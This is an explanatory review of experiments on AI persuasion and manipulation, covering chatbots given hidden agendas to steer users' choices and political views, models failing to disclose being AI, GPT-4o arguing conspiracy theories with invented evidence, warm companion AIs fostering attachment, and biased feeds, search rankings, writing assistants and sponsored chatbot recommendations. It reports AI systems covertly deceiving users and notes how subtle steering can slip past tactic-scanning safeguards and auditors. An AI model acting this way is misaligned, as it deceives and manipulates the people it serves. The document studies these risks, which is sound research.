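Quiz takers knew that their chat partner, human or AI, might be trying to mislead them, but people who ask an assistant for advice usually assume it is on their side. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it isn't. The 233 participants faced imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that was over budget, one with a subscription that became expensive over time, and one available only to pre-order, with hardly any reviews.

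Each participant rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant, another had one with secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third had one with the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, about 42 per cent of people switched to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant, compared with 13 per cent with the neutral one. In the financial problems, around 60 per cent switched with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral assistant, 28 and 36 per cent, but the gap is large either way.

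At least three quarters of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. But some mentioned signs of a hidden motive, most often (29 per cent) when an assistant with the list of tactics gave financial advice.

These numbers are striking, but the study was small and artificial. The products had no brand names, the budget belonged to an imaginary customer, and nobody bought anything. Participants had little information beyond a short description and the assistant's opinion, so they were easy to mislead.

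Google DeepMind ran a much larger test with some money at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear. Another third talked to a version that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest read cards that made a one-sided case. Afterwards, everyone had chances to act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The supplements, funds and charities were invented.

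The results depended heavily on the subject:

- **Finance:** Both versions of the AI changed people's investment choices more than the cards did, and persuaded more people to stake bonus money on the result.
- **Policy:** Both versions changed more opinions than the cards and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but donations showed no clear difference.
- **Health:** The version with manipulative tactics reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but neither version clearly increased the number who would pay for a trial of the supplement. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that people already had.

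The cards in the health experiments were made to look like reviews from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safeguards.

In the policy experiments, the AI used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. The version with these instructions was no more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that giving the AI a list of tactics did not lead to more harmful choices.

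An assistant can steer people without guilt trips or false urgency, so a safeguard that scans conversations for those tactics can miss it. This also makes the results harder to classify, because an AI that conceals its goal but argues honestly falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation. Neither study included an assistant that disclosed its goal, so we can't tell from them how much the concealment mattered.

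### Signing a real petition

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested whether AI can get people to take a real political action (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*). They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, who talked to an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the AI tried to get people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

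The AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. These are large effects for a petition, similar to or larger than many effects of face-to-face canvassing.

The best methods for getting signatures differed from the best methods for changing opinions. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to change people's views but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Having people plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2, and letting the AI combine all the methods added 23.7. The comparison found no detectable link between how far a version of the AI moved opinions and how many signatures it got. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. They may be right,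 but the comparison covered only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. Those eight were all about equally good at getting signatures, so a moderate link would have been easy to miss.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. The AI got them to do something they were already inclined to do, which is the "ordinary human" level of the five-level scale. It had less success with a more tedious request, which was to raise money for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times. Participants who had talked to the persuasive AI clicked only 2.3 more times on average, and even this result depended on one of the eight petitions.

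### Disclosure, labels and warnings

A popular proposal for protecting people is to tell them when they are dealing with AI. Laws in the EU and California require this disclosure in some cases, but models don't reliably provide it. The UK AI Security Institute's *RealityTest* (2026) placed models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent or a companion, then asked them directly whether they were human, using the words of real people from 49 countries. The 17 text models said they were AI between 8 and 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and six speech models did so between 10 and 57 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 13 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 86 per cent. Evasive answers counted as failures, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model claimed to be human.

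A single instruction to hide the fact brought even the best models below 30 per cent. Many people wouldn't ask. When researchers asked people what they would say to find out, only 31 per cent of the replies contained a direct question. People were less direct in dating scenarios, perhaps because the question would offend a real match.

Knowing that AI wrote a message may not protect people from being persuaded by it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read a message about a policy that was labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this effect.

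Other studies had different results. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, and others in which labels mattered little. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can rate an argument lower because AI wrote it and still be influenced by it. In one study in the survey, participants rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. Tomaino's results even suggest that a label could make a conversation more persuasive.

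AI labels would be more useful where the lie is about identity, as when a man doesn't know that his online girlfriend is a language model, which is the most important fact about the relationship. Readers who learn that AI wrote an argument about taxes still have to decide whether the argument is good.

General warnings don't seem to be enough to protect people either. Liu and colleagues told all their quiz takers that the other party might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", and Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 points. The warning may have helped somewhat, but there was no unwarned group to compare against.

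### Corrections, accuracy instructions and refusals

Specific corrections work much better. After Costello and colleagues had an AI promote a conspiracy theory, they told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in another conversation. In the first experiment, this correction cut belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

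These corrections came under ideal conditions, immediately after the lies and from people who knew exactly what the lies were. A manipulator would not reveal which claims were false, and a fact-checker would first have to find the private conversation.

Accuracy instructions act earlier, by changing what the AI says. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its ability to debunk theories hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from the 15 per cent of conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory, often because it set out the facts and then ended up arguing against the theory.

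When the AI did argue for the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its former effect. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which is called paltering. A fact-checker who checked every claim in such a conversation might find no errors.

GPT-5.2's own safeguards gave the strongest protection. When told to promote the conspiracy theory and allowed to lie, the model argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. But these safeguards protect people only from someone who has to use GPT-5.2 as OpenAI released it. OpenAI could train the model differently, and the first experiment showed that further training can remove GPT-4o's safeguards. An outsider could also have switched to Claude, Grok or Gemini, which promoted the theory at least 88 per cent of the time.

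## Trials of chatbots used over weeks

Ordinary chatbot use differs from these experiments in ways that could make persuasion harder or easier. People choose what to talk about, so a chatbot may have few chances to promote a particular view. But they also return to the same assistant day after day, which gives it time to gain their trust and repeat its claims.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

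Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chat assistant with a secret agenda. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Like commercial assistants, it had web search, voice and file uploads, and users could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they normally used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5.

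For four weeks, participants got used to the assistant and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The open group (632 people) used an ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The control group (1,106 people) also used an ordinary assistant, but their conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

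The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when someone mentions work or money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy as a response to jobs lost to AI. The hidden instructions let the assistant raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Another AI model looked for mentions that seemed forced and deleted those in a reply's last paragraph.

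After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or about half a point. One survey question asked about payments of $1,500 a month. If support for the payments had counted as a yes vote in a referendum, the covert arguments would have moved the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

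The covert effect is hard to tell apart from zero, since its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 SD. Even the top of that range is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The researchers also asked about basic income in weekly surveys and found no detectable effect in any week and no clear sign that one was building up.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

The obvious explanation is that the subject seldom came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home screen, which raised that share to 60 per cent by the end. Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. With those excluded, the hidden instructions raised the share of people who saw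 the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points.

The intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD includes people the arguments never reached. Dividing it by the share reached gives the effect on those who did see an argument:

*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD*

This assumes that the instructions affected people only through those conversations. If rarity fully explained the tenfold gap between the two methods, the people reached would have moved by about 0.36 SD, like the open group. They moved about a fifth as far. Half the group was never reached, which explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of about five needs another explanation.

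The brevity of the covert messages probably explains much of this. A typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income had 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open chat. People who saw the assistant argue its side saw this in an average of 2.7 conversations, so they read roughly 150 words on the subject over eight weeks, scattered among answers to other questions. The open group read more than that in one sitting, and the chatbot could answer their objections.

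The results for supporters and opponents of basic income fit this explanation. Supporters changed their views more than opponents in the open conversation (0.42 SD against 0.22), but less in the covert group (0.022 against 0.057). The assistant raised the subject less often when arguing against the policy, and it often acknowledged the benefits before expressing doubt. However, more brief mentions didn't seem to increase persuasion. The third of people whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

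Timing matters too. The open group gave their opinions straight after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. (This comparison is less reliable, because people's own use of the assistant determined who was in it.)

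The effect of the open conversation would presumably have faded too. Velez and colleagues had planned to check four weeks later but cancelled the survey because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as far as the AI's did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.05 SD would be left after several months, not much more than the covert campaign achieved. So part of the tenfold gap may come from measuring the open conversation's effect at its peak.

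### How often politics comes up

Basic income was a favourable subject because people talk to assistants about money. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in another 4.5 per cent. Abortion came up in 0.04 per cent, immigration in 0.3 per cent and the war in Iran in 0.7 per cent. Only about 0.7 per cent of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the trial ran until a few weeks before them.

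Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Of these, 0.51 per cent involved elections or voting, and 5.75 per cent involved politics, public policy or social issues. About one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

These are shares of conversations, so they understate how many people a chatbot could reach over several weeks. People in the covert group averaged about 65 conversations over the eight weeks. At Claude's rates, a person with that many would touch on politics in the broad sense three or four times, but only about one person in three would bring up an election. Those who do are probably among the people most interested in politics, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

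A chatbot's covert agenda has more effect when users are already discussing the subject. During the third week of the trial's warm-up period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had hidden instructions to argue to half the participants that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks.

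For this reason, the result for basic income shouldn't be applied to every kind of influence. A company that sells phones can wait for Dana to ask whether hers needs replacing, but a company that wants to change users' politics has to wait for a relevant conversation or start one.

### What users noticed

Hiding the agenda only partly worked. Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about a seventh of a point. This drop in willingness was 0.11 standard deviations, about three times the size of the covert campaign's effect on opinion.

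Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, and that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly. Pushing harder would probably increase that cost. People rated the open chatbot 1.55 SD more likely than a neutral one to be trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 SD for the covert chatbot. The researchers also took 437 messages that had led the covert chatbot to bring up basic income and generated new replies to them under the open instructions. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the open ones.

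This drawback is real but may not stop a determined company. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Since everyone earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, we can't tell from the trial whether unpaid users would have left. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary customers. And a company whose users had no better alternative could get away with annoying them slightly.

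Outsiders might also notice covert persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers change. In May 2025, users quickly noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. An assistant that changed its message for each user, as the one in the trial did, would be harder to catch because auditors would have to pose as several kinds of user.

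### What a more determined company could do

The trial covered a subject on which people's views are easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. Participants also received payments and suggested topics to keep them talking, which ordinary users don't get.

But a company could go much further than the researchers, who changed only the assistant's instructions. It could train the model to persuade, which made chatbots more effective in the experiments described earlier. It could also give the assistant biased sources, let it argue at length, or use a more persuasive model. In a test before the trial, a single conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Only 28 per cent of participants used Claude at any point in the eight weeks, so most used only the less persuasive model.

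Four weeks is also a short time to build trust. The covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand (0.060 SD versus 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that a few discreet remarks from a fairly new assistant change little, but much weaker evidence about the influence of an assistant that someone has relied on for years.

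### Seventy-three people out of 8,000

Outsiders must first get people to start a conversation, which is hard. Researchers offered Facebook users a dollar to talk politics with an AI. About 8,000 people saw the advertisement, and 73 had a conversation of at least two rounds. This account comes from *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, which retells it from Science's *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds* (August 2026).

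The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). Of the 8,253 people who saw the study's advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation had the same lasting effect as in the paper's survey experiments, 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

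People ignore most advertisements, and many of the 8,253 probably scrolled past this one without reading it, so the result doesn't show that 99 per cent of people refuse to discuss politics with an AI. It measures how hard it is for a stranger to start a conversation. The difficulty in the eight-week trial was different, because the assistant had plenty of conversations but few chances to bring up politics.

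Chen and colleagues also compared costs. The paid advertisement cost $2.64 per conversation, including the cost of running the chatbot, or $53 per vote gained. Recruiting people through a survey website would cost $48 per vote, and an advertisement without payment would cost $74. They estimated that an ordinary campaign video costs $100 per vote, more than any of these three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot.

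However, the comparison favours the chatbot, because the researchers assumed that it would work as well in real life as in their experiments but that the video would keep only 1 per cent of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. At the middle estimate of 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot. The researchers concluded that chatbots posed little additional threat for the time being, mainly because campaigns could not easily use them to reach large numbers of people.

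### Trials of attachment and dependence

Companion apps may not lack opportunities to influence users, since people come to them to talk about their lives. Two large trials tested whether weeks of conversation make people attached to an AI.

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. After allowing for time spent, people who used either voice, even the emotionally engaging one, were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. People with personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those with a free choice. These advantages faded among heavier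 users.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked, and lonely people may simply have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of use left people better or worse off than no use.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied the AI's behaviour more sharply. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B that made it seek a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express feelings and claim experiences of its own, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers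 made five versions of the model, each with the pattern set to a different strength. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session.

The warmer versions were more engaging at first, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. People with a relationship-seeking AI also became more attached to it. They were sadder when a week's conversations ended, by 6 points on average, but this gap grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. A moderately warm version produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest put some people off. By the researchers' measure, a typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that moderate level.

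At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a single-session trial, which suggests that people weren't just being polite, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. The test also doesn't show that warmth was responsible, because people were on average about as likely to say goodbye to the cold versions as to the warm ones.

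Kirk and colleagues looked for signs of dependency by identifying people who grew sadder about the conversations ending while enjoying them less. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of people. It appeared in about one more person for every 23 given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when they also talked about personal matters instead of politics. The pattern is based on people's ratings and is not a diagnosis, and a month with a warm AI had no detectable effect on mental health or loneliness. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports from a review of 12 studies that people form bonds with AI that matter to them, but that the studies fall short of showing true psychological attachment or addiction.

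### Whether attachment makes people easier to influence

Neither trial shows whether attached users are easier to influence, which is the most important question for control over a mind. Persuasion was not among the four main outcomes in Fang and colleagues' trial. Kirk and colleagues collected data that could test this. Half their participants rated their support for British policies before and after discussing them with an AI that argued for one side. But the main results don't compare how far the warm and cold versions changed those ratings.

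There is some indirect evidence that a warm AI can influence people. People with a warm AI were a little more likely to act on its advice or to want to discuss problems with it. After a month, their belief that AI is conscious was also 5 points higher on a 100-point scale, whereas a single session had no detectable effect. The AI's manner changed this belief without the AI having to argue for it. But this was a belief about AI, and it doesn't follow that the same AI could change someone's vote.

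Warmth can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant became less persuasive when it was either warm or adapted to the user's context, and one with both features did no better than one with neither. Kirk and colleagues' warmer versions were more sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. That may please people and strengthen their existing views, but it is a poor way to persuade them of different ones.

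All this evidence comes from brief contact with an AI that people had not chosen. Participants in each of the attachment trials spent about two to four hours with it in total over the month.

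## Experiments on feeds, search results and suggestions

The Facebook users who passed up an offer of a dollar to talk politics with an AI saw it in a feed where an algorithm had chosen what else appeared. Feeds, search engines and writing assistants can influence people without arguing for anything, by selecting what people see, what comes first, or which endings to suggest for a half-written sentence.

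### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show someone, a typical feed algorithm estimates how likely that person is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

*score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …*

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Here is an invented example with three posts that Dana might see. A like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 5.

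| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's baby | 40% | 2% | 0% | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| A report on the town budget | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 8% | 2% | 0.31 | 0.95 |

Raising the weight of a comment from 2 to 10 moves the insult from last place to first. Perhaps the engineers thought that comments were a sign of lively conversation, and nobody wanted Dana to see more insults. (What happens when a system trains itself on people's reactions is a subject for a later section.)

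### Facebook's experiments

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words, others saw fewer with negative words, and control groups lost posts at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Users wrote around 200 words each that week, so at that rate the average person would have written one fewer positive word every five weeks. The researchers also counted words rather than measuring moods, and people whose friends seem gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact.

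The study is better known for the dispute over consent. Facebook had relied on its general data policy instead of asking users whether they wanted to take part. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that this may not have fully met the principles of informed consent.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later worked with academics on a set of experiments with volunteers around the 2020 US election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the one most relevant to the worry about echo chambers. The experiment lasted three months and included 23,377 users. In the treatment group's feeds, the researchers pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Posts from these sources made up 36 per cent of what the treatment group saw, compared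 with 54 per cent for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly. Removing reshared posts made no difference to attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

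### Experiments on X

Researchers have found ways to study X without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 Americans a browser extension that rearranged their X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. For one week, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds.

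People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were nearly as large as the effects. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan hostility, which makes the shifts sound much larger. Anger and sadness also changed by around 4 or 5 points in surveys inside the feed, but these changes were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

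That experiment used a ranking the researchers had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the users who had previously used the chronological feed, about a quarter of the total, switching to the algorithmic one shifted views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

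Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other three quarters. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed after the algorithm was turned off. The explanation is plausible, but people who had actively chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

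These results don't show that anyone at X planned the shift. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Why Facebook and X gave different results

The re-ranking experiment conflicts with the Meta studies less than it may seem. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw it as a direct challenge to them, but Nyhan and colleagues ruled out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more. The effect of X's algorithm on political views was about that size, and the re-ranking effect was about 0.1 SD if ratings of the other party had an SD of 20 degrees. Facebook's feed could have had an effect nearly as large as these without the Meta experiment detecting it.

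The platforms also differ in how much politics they carry. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but roughly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. Rearranging a feed that contains few political posts is unlikely to change anyone's political views.

The experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, whereas Facebook's chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content but less uncivil language. The effects of those changes may have partly cancelled out. Meta's experiments mostly removed something from the feeds of people who had used the ranked feed for years. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about whom people follow, the ranked feed had already had much of its influence before the experiments began.

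The Facebook comparison has another problem. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. During this period, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent. The control group was therefore using a feed with less untrustworthy news than usual, which could have made the normal algorithm look less harmful than it was.

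### Search rankings and undecided voters

The largest effects of selection on voting come from experiments with search results. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India. In the American experiments, people read short descriptions of the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but the order favoured one candidate, favoured the other, or was mixed. In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, the number who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37 per cent. The researchers could hide the bias by placing one or two pages favouring the other candidate near the top.

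The 37 per cent is a relative increase. If half the group had supported the candidate beforehand, support would have risen from 50 to about 69 per cent, or 19 percentage points. That is still a very large effect, but the conditions were ideal for producing it. The American participants knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, had no other source of information, and answered straight after searching. The effect was smaller in the Indian experiment, where people were choosing between familiar politicians in their own 2014 election.

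Other researchers have questioned whether the order of search results itself persuades people. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results, ranked with varying degrees of bias. Opinions changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking. People seemed to adopt the view that most of the pages they read supported, so a biased ranking may matter only if it keeps them from reading the other side.

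Evidence that a biased search engine could move votes also doesn't show that one has. Epstein has claimed that Google moved at least 2.6 million votes towards Hillary Clinton in 2016. He got this number by combining his laboratory results with a bias that his team detected in the search results of 95 people. Nobody measured whether those search results changed any votes. Robertson later worked on a study of real searches, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023), whose title gives its main finding.

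In a 2017 follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues, an alert about the bias cut the shift from 39 to 22 per cent, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14 per cent. Alternating results for the two candidates eliminated the shift.

### Writing assistants with opinions

AI writing suggestions can influence the writer's opinions as well as the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant set up to favour one side. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's side.

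Two larger experiments, with 2,582 people, extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found that people's views moved towards the assistant's. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a shift of almost half a point on a five-point scale. Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved people about as far, though on a different issue, basic income.

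Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views, so the effect can't come only from agreeing with words they had put in their own essays. They had still read the suggestions while deciding what to think, and some of these contained short arguments. For example, one suggestion completed "In my view" with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

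In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with such an assistant, participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions determined which ideas they considered. Dana may know good reasons for and against the death penalty, but a steady supply of reasons against it leaves her fewer chances to think of reasons for it. Longer suggestions may be more influential, according to research cited in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024).

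Roughly three quarters of the people with a biased assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce its effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. People who see a bias alert on a search page can respond to it, for example by scrolling down to results about the other candidate, but writers can't easily disregard a persuasive half-sentence they have just read.

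Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, told Science News that to change an election's outcome "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". However, those people would have to use the biased assistant to write about something relevant to the election, and the shift would have to last until they voted. The participants wrote about capital punishment because researchers asked them to, but people probably use writing assistants mostly for email.

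### Sponsored recommendations in chatbots

Shopping is a more common subject, and companies will pay to influence it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a random choice would be sponsored about 20 per cent of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of books people named as promoted that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

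| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to sell the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but told to hide its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

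Putting a book first had little effect. The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote, especially about the other books. It described them briefly and flatly, or added doubts and caveats, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more. The labels made no significant difference.

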